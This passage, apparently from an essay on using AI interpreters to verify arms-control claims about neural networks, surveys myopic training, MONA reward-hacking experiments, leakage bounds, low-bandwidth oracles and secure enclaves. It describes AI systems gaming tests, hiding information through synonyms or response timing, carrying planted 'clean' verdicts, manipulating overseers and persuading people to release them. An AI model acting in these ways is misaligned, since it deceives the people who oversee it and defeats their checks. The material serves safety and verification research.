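If A and B train the interpreter only on practice networks and score every answer separately, training should discourage manipulation across cases. Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) explains why. If the interpreter gave a slightly worse answer on one case to make the next one easier, training would weaken the weights behind the worse answer. On the next case, it would strengthen whatever weights produced the easy answer, including many that had no part in the manipulation. The manipulating weights would receive the full penalty but only part of the reward, so training would tend to weaken them overall.

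Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, usually lacks this protection because it credits early actions with later rewards. Demski describes the argument as very rough intuition. A and B could strengthen it by fixing all the activations and correct answers before training starts, so that none of the interpreter's answers could affect a later example.

However, although such training avoids rewarding far-sighted manipulation, it doesn't remove far-sighted aims that the interpreter develops in some other way. Demski notes that a network might learn to plan internally and give myopic answers in training while having longer-term aims. If it expected good scores to get it chosen for the real inspection, it would answer as truthfully on practice networks as a myopic interpreter would. The two would receive the same scores, so the training couldn't favour the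 myopic one.

Even a myopic agent, one that values only its own present reward, may act as if it cared about the future. *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021), which Hubinger co-wrote, describes a button that gives the agent 1 point now but takes away 10 points in the next round. A myopic agent should press it. In a variant, the loss falls on every agent after round 1,000, and the agent doesn't know which round it is in. If it expects its copies to choose as it does, and assigns probability *p* to being one of the later agents, its expected reward from pressing is 1 − 10*p* points, so it should refuse if *p* is above 10%.

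Erasing an interpreter's memory could leave it unable to tell its first run from its thousandth. It might then protect later copies in case it was one of them. A and B could tell it the run number, but it might not believe them. These are thought experiments about sophisticated reasoners, and the problem doesn't arise for a probe.

A and B would still benefit from erasing the interpreter's memory after each run, because stored memory could carry new aims from one inspection to the next. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) warns that an AI with short-sighted aims may acquire more ambitious ones during use, and that these could spread between copies through stored memory or shared text.

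### Testing what a model wants

B might try to test whether the interpreter cares only about its score. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a test of how strongly a model follows its grader, meaning whatever scores its answers. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader preferred a certain coding style and that another authority, such as the developer, preferred the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The difference between the copies' behaviour showed how far the model sided with the grader.

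They applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training, before any safety training. The grader's influence tended to grow as training went on, and the late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. To check the method, they tested a model that Redwood had trained to exploit its scoring. On one coding style, the gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

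These results make a score-seeking interpreter plausible and show that its honesty could depend on its beliefs about the score, but they don't show whether a model is myopic. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other aim. The argument for honesty works only in the first case, so B would need to tell the two apart. B would also need access to the interpreter's weights to train the two copies.

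*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* (2023) describes simpler tests, which offer a model a choice between a reward now and influence over its later environment. The results are hard to interpret for language models, because a model may just be imitating how people in its training text would choose.

### A planted trick needs no future benefit

Myopia restrains only the interpreter's own motives. If A trains the interpreter to report "clean" whenever it recognizes A's network, it can lie without gaining anything, now or later. *Open Problems with Myopia* points out that any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, and "report clean now" is one such goal. Myopia therefore addresses both states' fear of an interpreter with its own aims, but not B's fear of a rigged one. B would need a separate check on the builder. Myopia also doesn't address A's fear of leaks,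 because B could train a myopic interpreter to smuggle out secrets in its present answer.

### Experiments with short-sighted training

If the interpreter is an agent, it could manipulate an inspection over several steps. It might choose easy tests for A's network and then cite the good results as evidence that the network is clean. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a method for preventing this kind of behaviour.

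Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and all later ones:

*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

MONA credits each action only with its immediate reward plus an approval score from an overseer, who estimates how useful the action will be later without seeing what it leads to. The agent can learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings, giving both the same rewards within each:

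- **Writing tests.** A language model wrote ten tests for a programming task, then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but did better on the held-back tests. The researchers repeated each method ten times.
- **Judging loans.** A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision 100% of the time, and cash flow 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Both methods kept the penalty below 0.002 out of 1, but the ordinary model learned to hint at nationality through the wording of its summary. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance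 fell sharply. The MONA model's performance didn't change, and it scored about as well as anyone could without using nationality.
- **Blocking a camera.** In a simple grid game, an agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then scored with both. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

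The test-writing experiment is the closest to an inspection, because the model weakened its own evidence in the first step to get a better result in the second. But MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as Farquhar and colleagues' example of a model that tells users what they want to hear. A false verdict is also a single answer, so MONA could discourage an agent from skewing its investigation but couldn't stop it from giving the verdict its overseer would like best.

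The approval must also not depend on results. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decisions that a separate, frozen model made from the summary. The trained model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the cheating returned. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the camera game and studies approval that a system learns rather than is given. It treats the choice of approval method as an open problem, because approval that depends more on results makes MONA more like ordinary reinforcement learning.

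### What a short-sighted investigator may fail to learn

Myopic training makes it harder for an agent to learn an investigation whose early steps lead to reward only later. For example, the agent that could find the voltage cut-off for A's sabotage in about ten tests by repeatedly halving the range might earn 1 point for finding it on the tenth test. Ordinary training with *γ* = 0.99 would then give the first test a credit of 0.99⁹, or about 0.91, while myopic training without approval would give it none.

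An overseer could easily solve this by approving tests that halve the range. It is harder to approve a useful experiment when no overseer can see its purpose in advance. Farquhar and colleagues compare such experiments to a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a mistake to top players and made sense only after the game. They doubt that MONA could learn such a move. An inspection agent trained with MONA might likewise never learn an unusual line of questioning that would expose A's sabotage.

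A and B could compromise by letting the agent plan a few steps ahead. In the camera game, a longer planning horizon helped when approval was unreliable but made cheating more likely. At some horizons, the agent got good results without cheating even when approval was quite noisy. That is encouraging, but the researchers could find a suitable horizon because they knew what cheating looked like in their game.

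Some training methods also make a model myopic within a single answer. Language models predict one word fragment at a time, but ordinary training also shapes their early computations to help with later fragments. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes informal experiments that blocked this effect in four models with 117 million to 1.5 billion weights. Blocking it barely reduced the smallest model's performance, but the loss grew with model size. The post gives no figures and warns against treating the result as strong evidence.

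It would be enough for A and B to let the interpreter use its early computations freely and score only the finished verdict. If it also worked from a fixed set of recordings and answered once, it wouldn't have to learn which experiments to run before answering, so myopic training would reduce its performance only a little. Performance could fall much more for an agent that chose its own experiments.

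## How much can an interpreter say if it may answer only yes or no?

Even if an interpreter works from fixed recordings and answers only once, a written report could leak A's secrets by accident or by design. If the two states instead agree on a short list of possible answers, A can calculate the most that the interpreter could leak. None of the other limits gives either side such an exact guarantee.

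### Counting what an answer can reveal

Information theory measures leaks in bits, and one bit is the most that a single yes or no can reveal on average. Suppose B may ask *K* questions, and the interpreter has to pick each answer from a list of *n*. Let *X* stand for A's secrets, *Y* for the complete series of answers, and *H* for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. Then

leak = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*X*) ≤ *H*(*Y*) ≤ log₂(*n*ᴷ) = *K* × log₂ *n*

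The leak is how much the answers reduce B's uncertainty about the secrets. It always equals how much knowing the secrets would reduce B's uncertainty about the answers, so it can't exceed B's initial uncertainty about the answers. That uncertainty is greatest when all *n*ᴷ possible series of answers are equally likely, which gives the last term. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves more generally that a computer program can leak at most the logarithm of the number of its possible outputs.

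Rowstron's *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) applies this bound to an AI auditor that may answer about 40 questions per session, each only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most 2 bits (log₂ 4), so a session leaks at most about 80 bits. If A's network has a trillion 16-bit weights, it holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, and B would need about 2 × 10¹¹ sessions to extract them. At twenty minutes a session, that would take about 7.6 million years.

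A free-text report can leak much more. A 1,000-word report, with each word chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000, could carry 1,000 × log₂ 100,000, or about 16,600 bits, as much as 208 of Rowstron's sessions. A report that used the full amount would look like gibberish, but a readable one could still hide a message. If one word in five has a synonym that fits equally well, the interpreter can encode 200 bits in its choice of synonyms without anyone noticing. Even at 16,600 bits per report, B would need nearly a billion reports to copy the weights. The more realistic danger for A is that one page of plain English is enough to explain a new training method.

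The interpreter's answers can't leak more than 80 bits whatever happens inside it, even if B built it and trained it to leak as much as possible. A can therefore limit this leak without understanding the interpreter's billions of weights. A has to trust only the short program that blocks any answer not on the list and the hardware that stops information from getting out any other way. The pass-or-fail warhead devices had the same advantage in principle, though their hosts still had to worry about the electronics.

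Most yes-or-no answers leak less than the maximum of one bit. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) gives the example of a program that checks a random 64-bit password. Its reply to a guess leaks about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits on average, because the guesser already knew the guess was almost certainly wrong. A reply leaks a full bit on average only if "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand. If B thought there was a 10% chance of sabotage, a perfectly accurate verdict would give B 0.47 bits on average.

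Averages can mislead when B sees only one series of answers and might be lucky. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) therefore discusses a measure based on how much an output improves an observer's chance of guessing the secret. This measure gives a similar limit. B has one best guess for each possible series of answers, and before the inspection none of these guesses was more likely to be right than B's best guess at that time. With *N* possible series, the answers can multiply B's chance of success by at most *N*. An 80-bit session allows at most 2⁸⁰ series, so B's chance of guessing a random 256-bit key afterwards is at most 1 in 2¹⁷⁶.

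### Secrets small enough to leak

Eighty bits can still be enough to reveal a small secret. With forty yes-or-no questions, B could find four of A's most closely guarded numbers by repeated halving, the method that located the voltage cut-off in ten tests. These might be the network's size, the amount of training data, the cost of the training run and the share of the data that other AI systems wrote.

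Rowstron describes an even simpler attack, in which the inspector asks, "Is the first bit of the secret key 1?" and then asks the same about each remaining bit. An honest interpreter with access to a 256-bit key would reveal it in 256 questions, or seven sessions of 40. An interpreter that B had rigged to use all four answers as a code would need only four sessions. If B had already stolen an encrypted copy of A's weights, the key would be worth as much as the weights. A therefore needs to limit the total number of questions over the life of the agreement, as well as the number per session. Erasing the interpreter's memory doesn't help, because B remembers the earlier answers.

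Rowstron also suggests letting the host approve each question before the auditor answers it. As host, A would reject a question about a key, but might also reject one that came too close to exposing real sabotage. A single-task interpreter avoids this dispute because the two states agree on its one question in advance. Its yes-or-no verdict on sabotage then leaks at most one bit, which A has already agreed to reveal.

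### Leaks through timing

The calculation has to include everything that B can observe. If the interpreter can crash or refuse to answer, silence counts as another answer. Response time can also carry information. Suppose a rigged interpreter delays each answer by one of 64 durations that B can tell apart. The delay adds 6 bits to the 2 bits in the answer, so 40 questions could leak 320 bits, enough for the whole 256-bit key in one session.

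An interpreter can also leak information by accident through timing, since longer answers take longer to generate. *Whisper Leak* (2025) shows that an eavesdropper can infer the topic of a user's prompt from the size and timing of the encrypted packets that carry a model's reply. It also cites earlier research in which the number of text fragments in a model's output depended on the category the model had chosen. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026), researchers ran a language model on one AI chip and a timing program on another chip in the same server. Without sending the model anything, they could estimate the length of its answers (with a correlation of 0.71 to 0.80) and infer whether it had refused a request, though the method did not work reliably on every run.

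Even a one-word verdict can leak information through its timing if the interpreter reasons at length first. B might infer from a long delay that the interpreter had found something odd in A's network, even if it then answered "clean". Rowstron suggests making every response take the same time, for example 20 minutes, but did not build this in. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, make their model write a fixed number of fragments of text whatever the answer, then remove the padding. This prevents leaks through the answer's length, but their study does not cover other physical leaks from the hardware.

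### An AI model as the trusted third party

In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao asked how two millionaires could find out who was richer without revealing their wealth. *Auditor in a box*, a LessWrong post about replacing human intermediaries with a trusted computer, gives two countries checking a treaty as one example of this kind of problem. Cryptographers can solve Yao's puzzle with mathematical guarantees because comparing two numbers is a simple calculation, but nobody knows how to write "Has anyone trained this network to sabotage us?" as one.

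Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, propose using an AI model for such questions, inside what they call a Trusted Capable Model Environment. The parties agree on four things in advance. For the millionaires, these would be:

- a model, such as Google's open model Gemma;
- a prompt, which tells the model to answer "first" if the first number is bigger and "second" otherwise;
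- limits on the input, so that each millionaire can enter only a 32-bit whole number;
- limits on the output, so that only the words "first" and "second" can come out.

The environment must also meet three requirements. First, it must be stateless, meaning the model keeps nothing from one use to the next. Second, it must control the flow of information by fixed rules, and the parties must be able to verify that the agreed model, prompt and limits are in force. Third, the model must be trustworthy and capable enough for the task. Shumailov and colleagues consider all three only partly achievable at present.

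One of their examples resembles an arms inspection. A regulator wants to know whether a company stores its users' passwords safely, but the company doesn't want to reveal its software. The two agree on a model and a prompt, let the model read the company's code and database, and allow it to answer only "yes" or "no". For A and B, the database would be the network's weights and activations, and the prompt would be the question about sabotage.

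These guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography because they depend on the model's behaviour and the security of the hardware, rather than on mathematical problems that researchers have good reason to think are hard. Shumailov and colleagues regard part of this weakness as permanent, because human language is too imprecise to turn every question into a mathematical function. Nobody can prove that the model will give the right answer if the parties can't define that answer exactly.

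Running the model under cryptographic protection would hide A's data without trusted hardware, but it is very slow. Duddu and He cite one system that takes about five minutes to produce each word fragment with a small language model. Secure enclaves, by contrast, slowed models by less than 7% in tests they cite. Cryptographic protection also wouldn't make the model's answer correct.

In *AIs as Trusted Third Parties*, the security expert Bruce Schneier says, as Baker and colleagues do, that an AI has an advantage over a human go-between because people can erase what it has learned. Both sides can also test the same model in their own laboratories as often as they like before agreeing to use it. How much B learns from these tests depends on how good its practice networks are. In March 2025 Schneier called the idea "mostly science fiction", and the evidence at the time supported him. Shumailov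 and colleagues had asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, to check solutions to a colouring puzzle, and it was right only 35% of the time, though that figure is now out of date.

Duddu and He have since built a working version on real enclave hardware, using three open models with seven to nine billion weights. Their design lets the model answer in free text, unlike the yes-or-no designs. They train the model to resist prompts that try to extract secrets, and a second model checks each answer and has it rewritten if it reveals a secret. In tests on questions about private documents, hostile prompts made the unprotected models reveal secrets, either directly or in paraphrase, in 59% to 100% of answers. With both protections, the rate fell to between 1% and 3%.

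That is a large improvement, but the figures depend on which secrets and attacks the researchers tried. They counted a leak only if their software had marked the secret, so they describe the measured rates as a lower bound. The model that judged whether an answer leaked was also the same type as the model that filtered the answers, so both could have missed the same paraphrases. An interpreter limited to "yes" or "no" needs no such judge, because a simple program can check its answers. For a state protecting its most valuable network, a fixed limit on answers is probably better than a filter that usually works.

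### An auditor with four answers

Rowstron's *Agentic Witnessing* uses three AI agents to test how much an inspector can learn from very short answers. The inspector's agent breaks a broad question into smaller ones. The auditor, which is supposed to run in a secure enclave, examines the host's files and answers each small question. The host's agent allows the auditor only to list, search and read files. The inspector's agent chooses each question based on the answers so far, then writes a verdict without seeing any files or explanations.

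Rowstron tried this on 21 published computer science papers with publicly available code, treating the code as if it were secret. The inspector's agent had a copy of the paper and had to settle five broad questions, including whether the code implemented what the paper described and whether it produced the paper's results. When given the right paper, the agent answered yes to the first of these for 18 of the 21 repositories and to the second for 19. Rowstron checked the exceptions and found the agent's criticisms reasonable.

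As a control, Rowstron repeated the test after giving the inspector's agent a randomly chosen paper from the rest of the set instead of the correct one. The agent answered no to both questions for all 21 repositories. This shows that the agents did not simply approve everything, a known weakness of AI judges. But the control was easy, because a randomly chosen paper usually describes a completely different system. A hidden objective is more like code that matches its paper except in a few lines.

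More worryingly, 18 of the 63 answers to the other three broad questions changed in the control, although those questions were about the code itself and the choice of paper should not have affected them. They covered whether the code was complete and tested, whether it was of production or prototype quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. The cryptography verdict changed for eight repositories, switching between yes and no for five of them. Rowstron judges that the changed verdicts were mostly borderline and advises reading the full verdict rather than relying on the final word. A and B could not follow that advice if they had agreed to release only one word.

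Rowstron also gave Gemini CLI, a Google coding tool, full access to the code and the papers. It disagreed with 11 of the 105 verdicts, none of them about whether the code matched the paper. In one case it found that the source files were empty skeletons, although the inspector's agent had called the code complete. Limiting the answers therefore seems to have reduced accuracy fairly little on these questions. However, both systems ran on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so they may have made some of the same mistakes, and Rowstron did not check every claim by hand.

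With the right paper, each audit took about 20 to 85 minutes and used 23 to 54 small questions. At 2 bits per answer, an audit could have leaked at most 46 to 108 bits, depending on the number of questions. That is a good trade for the host if the inspector learns something useful about a whole repository. The agents could also be quite precise. When Rowstron ran the system on a draft of its own paper, it correctly reported that the code lacked the question limit described in the text.

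The experiment didn't test the privacy of the arrangement in practice. Rowstron's computer had no secure enclave, so software imitated one. The auditor also sent the files' contents over the internet to Google's model, so Google could see them even though the inspector could not. Rowstron describes a choice between a small open model, which is more private because it can run entirely inside the enclave, and a stronger remote model, which gives better answers. All the reported results come from the remote model, and A is unlikely to agree to send its weights to an outside company. Duddu and He's work shows that a small model can run in a real enclave, but not that it would match the remote model's results.

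Rowstron's auditor also had an easier job than an interpreter, because it read source code and documents written for people. To inspect a neural network, it would need other tools, such as probes or activation oracles, and their errors would carry over into its one-word answers. The host can also write material to mislead an AI auditor, whatever it inspects.

### Oracles with a short list of answers

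Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed short answers for another reason, to stop an AI from persuading people to release it. Their "low-bandwidth oracle" can choose only from a list of answers that people believe to be safe. They imagine an AI of unlimited intelligence that wants to escape, and assume that at least one possible message would work. If the AI can only answer yes or no, it almost certainly can't send such a message. People who need more detailed answers can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

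A fixed list of answers helps partly because it stops the interpreter from choosing its wording. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that an oracle with a lot of freedom in wording its answer may choose words that make its own prediction come true. For A and B, a fixed list means that the interpreter can't flatter the inspectors, frighten them or bury a warning in a reassuring report.

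Safe answers can become dangerous in combination. Suppose people believe that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so answering it takes 10 bits. They might ask two oracles for 5 bits each. If they can't check the first half of the answer before they have the second, the two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous 10-bit message. A single oracle with goals beyond its current answer could do the same over several questions, so Armstrong and O'Rourke also require the oracle to be myopic. A and B would face this risk if they split their inspection into many short questions, because they can't confirm each answer about A's network before asking the next one.

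Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), a post offering prizes for good questions to put to such oracles, acknowledges that, for the sake of this safety, people can't ask whatever they like or have a long discussion with the oracle to clarify terms. A reader of the post pointed out that even a choice from a short list can do harm. If people ask an oracle which of several plans to follow, and one plan would stop a dangerous AI from which the oracle expects a reward, the oracle can recommend a different plan.

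### What a one-word verdict leaves out

If the interpreter answers "yes, sabotage", neither state gets the details it needs. B would want to know which companies were affected and what the security holes looked like, so that it could repair software already running in its hospitals. It would also want to know whether the network weakens one program in a million or every program for the power grid. A, if innocent, would want to know what the interpreter had mistaken for sabotage.

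Both states also lose most of their grounds for appeal. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on checking AI agreements, expects AI inspectors to raise many false alarms. A cheating host could then persuade the other side to ignore a true one. Short answers make this easier because B can't point to anything that distinguishes the true alarm from the false ones.

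The most serious loss from a yes-or-no limit may be that the interpreter can't report unexpected findings. While checking A's network for sabotage against B, it might detect that the network tries to copy itself to other computers. Neither government would have intended this, and both would want to know. But the accurate answer to the agreed question would still be "no", so nobody would find out. Rowstron's inspector could follow up on answers, but would learn about the copying only by thinking to ask about it.

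The leakage bound shows that the two states could recover some of this at little cost:

| What the interpreter may release | Most it can leak |
|---|---|
| "Yes" or "no" | 1 bit |
| "Yes", "no" or "other serious finding" | 1.6 bits |
| One of eight levels of severity | 3 bits |
| A probability of sabotage, rounded to one of 16 values | 4 bits |
| The number of the most suspicious task out of 10,000 | 13.3 bits |
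| A 1,000-word report | 16,600 bits |

An interpreter that released a three-way verdict, a severity level, a probability and a task number would leak at most about 22 bits. The task number accounts for 13 of them, more than any other item, but it is probably the most useful, because the two states could give that task to the network again and have human experts examine the code. This would help A challenge a false accusation or B support a true one. A would have to accept that a rigged interpreter might use those 13 bits to send something else.

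Another solution is to record the reasons but restrict who can read them. Rowstron's auditor produces a full record of its reasoning and encrypts it so that only the host, A, can open it. A could then publish the record to defend itself against a false accusation from B. But if B doubted a "clean" verdict, it would need A to decrypt the record, and A would have a strong incentive to refuse.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a more even-handed arrangement for a related problem, in which one country must run another's classifier on its AI systems' inputs and outputs. The classifier may return only "permitted" or "not permitted", and a multinational committee could inspect the flagged cases on computers with no outside connection. Such a committee could receive the interpreter's reasons, including any unexpected findings. This brings back the problem of people remembering secrets, though fewer people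 would see them, and only when something had gone wrong. The committee would still miss sabotage that the interpreter passes as clean, because those cases never reach it, so A and B could also send it a random sample of clean verdicts.

### One bit is enough to deceive the inspector

An interpreter that always answers "clean" leaks zero bits. It would pass A's certification, but B would learn nothing from it. The leakage bound limits how much the interpreter reveals but doesn't ensure that its answers are true. A rigged interpreter can therefore hide A's sabotage by answering "clean", just as an unrigged one would for a network that hadn't been sabotaged.

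For the same reason, low-bandwidth oracles are a poor model for the inspector's side of the problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design is safe because every answer the oracle is allowed to give is harmless. In an inspection, a false "clean" is harmful, and the two states can't remove "clean" from the allowed answers.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a secure environment that examines the host's confidential records and releases only a statement in an agreed format. It distinguishes the host's trust that the environment will reveal nothing more from the inspector's trust that the statement is accurate. Restricting the format helps the host directly, but the inspector learns little from a "clean" verdict without some other reason to believe it.

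Short answers do help B, because they are easier to score on practice networks than a vague report, which somebody has to interpret first. They also make it harder for an interpreter with its own aims to sway the inspectors.

However, limiting the interpreter to yes or no takes away one of B's ways of catching lies. A dishonest interpreter could also lie in a long report, but it would have to make many claims, such as which tasks it had run, what it had measured and why an odd result was innocent. B could compare those claims with each other and with the network's behaviour. An answer of "clean" makes only one claim, which B has no way to check.

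## Can the other side check that the limits are real?

B can't check a verdict of "clean" directly, so it has to check the tool that produced the verdict. A has to check the tool too, because a promise that the tool can't leak gives A little assurance unless A can confirm it. The two states might agree on an interpreter with one task, no choice of experiments, no memory and two possible answers. Each would then need evidence that only this interpreter ran during the inspection.

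Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that software is easier to check than people. Human inspectors remember secrets, but engineers can write a program that stores and sends only what the job requires. Everyone involved can inspect its code "down to the byte" before it runs.

### What reading every byte can show

Harack's argument holds for ordinary software. A program that restricts an interpreter to "yes" or "no" needs only a few lines. It compares the answer with the two permitted words, sends it on if it matches either one, and blocks it otherwise. Programmers from both states can work out what each line does with every possible input. If A had added a line that turned "yes" into "no", B would find it.

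B could read all 16 billion bytes in the file of an interpreter with eight billion weights and still not learn what the weights do together. Reading the bytes can establish that two copies are identical, but not that the interpreter's reports are honest.

The argument still applies to everything around the interpreter, including the programs that choose the prompts, record the activations, filter the answer and erase the memory. So how much A and B can confirm depends on whether a limit is implemented in those programs or in the interpreter's weights.

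### Proving which weights ran

To confirm that the machine holds the agreed interpreter, A and B can compare fingerprints, as Scher and Thiergart proposed for detecting a swapped network. A hash function computes the fingerprint, and changing one weight changes it completely. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. A secure enclave can prove to an outsider which fingerprints it computed:

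1. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip computes fingerprints of its built-in software and of the program it has loaded. That program then computes the fingerprint of the weights.
3. The chip signs the fingerprints with its secret key.
4. A and B check the signature against a public key from the manufacturer, then compare the fingerprints with the ones they agreed on.

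*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that applies this method to AI safety tests. The method also seems practical for interpreters. Tinfoil (2026), which sells enclave services, reports that the organisation Pour Demain used enclaves to run the UK AI Security Institute's software for recording and changing activations, with an overhead of 33% to 38%.

Companies have begun to use enclaves for real evaluations. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial in which outside evaluators tested a small Google model. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see their prompts. An earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK institute used only public material, including the old open model GPT-2, as OpenMined, the nonprofit whose software ran both trials, acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind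 evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Harack had cited that earlier trial as evidence that private checks between organisations were already possible. The Google trial is better evidence because both sides had something to protect, but it ran on Google's cloud, so the evaluators relied on machines owned by the company they were evaluating.

### When the host owns the machine

An evaluator might reasonably trust Google's data centres, but B has much less reason to trust A's. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone with physical access to a server can forge an enclave's evidence using less than $1,000 of equipment. The researchers passed Nvidia's check for AI chips while running programs with no enclave protection. Earlier researchers had estimated that similar equipment would cost about $170,000.

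Intel (2025) responded that its enclaves are not meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind. According to Chuang and colleagues, AMD takes the same position, and Intel can't fix the weakness in current processors with an update. If the machine were in A's building, A could run a different program that returned "clean" and forge proof that the agreed interpreter had run. If it were in B's building, B could use a similar attack to read A's weights.

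*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than a hundred researchers and engineers, notes that enclaves also require trust in the company that designs and makes the chip and in how it manages the keys. If that company is based in A's country, B has to believe that A's government hasn't obtained the keys.

B can't settle the matter by examining the chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance* that an advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and nobody knows how to image them all without destroying the chip. In MacArthur and colleagues' procedure for warhead detectors, the inspector gets around a similar problem by taking apart a few randomly chosen copies. Sampling gives much less assurance here, because nobody can prove that the destroyed chips were identical to the ones in use. If a single altered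 chip is enough to break the system, a small random sample would probably miss it.

Harack accepts that enclaves may not hold up against a great power and proposes putting the machines in a neutral data centre that both states guard and monitor. A would first publish fingerprints of its network and records, so that it couldn't swap them later. Harack and colleagues think a crash programme could make a few key data centres verifiable in about a year. But they say it isn't yet clear whether a neutral data centre this secure can be built, partly because the cameras and sensors each state needs to monitor the building could leak secrets.

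### Repeating the training

Matching fingerprints prove that A and B have the same interpreter, but somebody could have rigged it during training. To rule that out, the two states could publish the training data and program, and each could train the interpreter on its own machines. If both runs produce the same fingerprint, neither state has added anything to the published data or program.

Training also uses random numbers, for example to set the starting weights and the order of the examples. If A chose them, it could train the interpreter thousands of times with different numbers and submit the version that was worst at detecting A's kind of sabotage. B's repeat run would still match, because A would have followed the stated recipe. A and B can prevent this by drawing the numbers jointly. Each picks a secret number and publishes its fingerprint. Once both fingerprints are public, the states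 reveal their numbers, and the sum determines all the randomness in the training. Neither can steer the result, because each fixed its own number before seeing the other's.

Even then, two honest runs on different chips usually produce different weights. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can affect the result. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in a 16-bit format common in AI, adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1:

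(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0

The second sum goes wrong because the format can't store −65,503 and rounds it to −65,504, so the 1 disappears. Chips from different product lines add numbers in different orders. Badash and colleagues report one short multiplication that gives 0 on one Nvidia chip and 0.0020 on another. Training repeats such operations so many times that the differences build up. B would then have two interpreters with different fingerprints and no easy way to tell whether rounding or A caused the difference.

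Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found a way to make the runs match. Both sides calculate with extra precision and round after each step, which removes most of the differences. A few results still fall so close to a rounding boundary that the two chips round them in opposite directions. When rounding to a whole number, for example, one chip might compute 0.4999 and round down while the other computes 0.5001 and rounds up. The side that trains first records which way it rounded the doubtful cases, and the other side rounds them the same way.

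This method produced identical weights on three types of Nvidia chip, both when training an image classifier with 23 million weights and when further training GPT-2, which has 117 million. The checking side had to correct only 20 to 25 values per training step. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and checking took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The first side also had to store a large record of its rounding.

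If the results don't match, the two sides can compare fingerprints of the weights, saved at regular intervals during training, and use binary search to find the first one that differs. A third party can then rerun the short stretch of training just before that fingerprint and see who departed from the recipe. Any number of states could take part, and one honest checker is enough to catch a trainer whose weights differ from what the recipe produces.

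The rounding record gives the first side a little freedom, since it could choose some rounding directions to suit itself. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough for the first side to plant a backdoor of its choice, but they leave open exactly what it could achieve.

A and B could avoid most of this trouble by using the same type of chip, on which Srivastava and colleagues got identical results every time. But a flaw the manufacturer built into that type would then affect both runs equally. Different types of chip make a better check, and Badash and colleagues have made them easier to use. Their software reproduces an Nvidia chip's matrix multiplications bit for bit on an ordinary processor, if the user knows which type of chip did the original work. Matrix multiplication makes up most of a network's computation, but they haven't yet reproduced a whole training run this way.

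### What a repeat run can't reach

Repeating the training works best for a probe. Probes are usually fitted with logistic regression. Srivastava and colleagues trained and checked a logistic regression in seven seconds on a task with 262,144 examples and 1,024 inputs. A probe for Llama-3.1-8B has four times as many inputs but may need only a few hundred examples.

However, the examples for A's probe are activations from A's secret network, which A won't let B take home, so the repeat run would have to happen in the sealed facility. Alternatively, A could give B a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that A had followed the recipe without revealing the data. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that produced such a proof for the same logistic regression task in 72 seconds. That is slow for a calculation this simple, but fast enough for an arms inspection. B would still need separate evidence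 that the activations came from A's network.

An activation oracle is harder to reproduce because most of its weights come from an existing model. Karvonen and colleagues' extra training took only ten hours on one chip, so A and B could repeat that part, though the model is nearly 70 times larger than the largest that Srivastava and colleagues matched. But training the original model takes far more computing, and few companies publish all the data they used. If the oracle starts as a copy of A's network, B can't repeat the original training. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that when a commercial service keeps its starting model secret, only auditors whom the owner trusts with the weights can check the further training.

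### Two small devices and a powerful machine that nobody trusts

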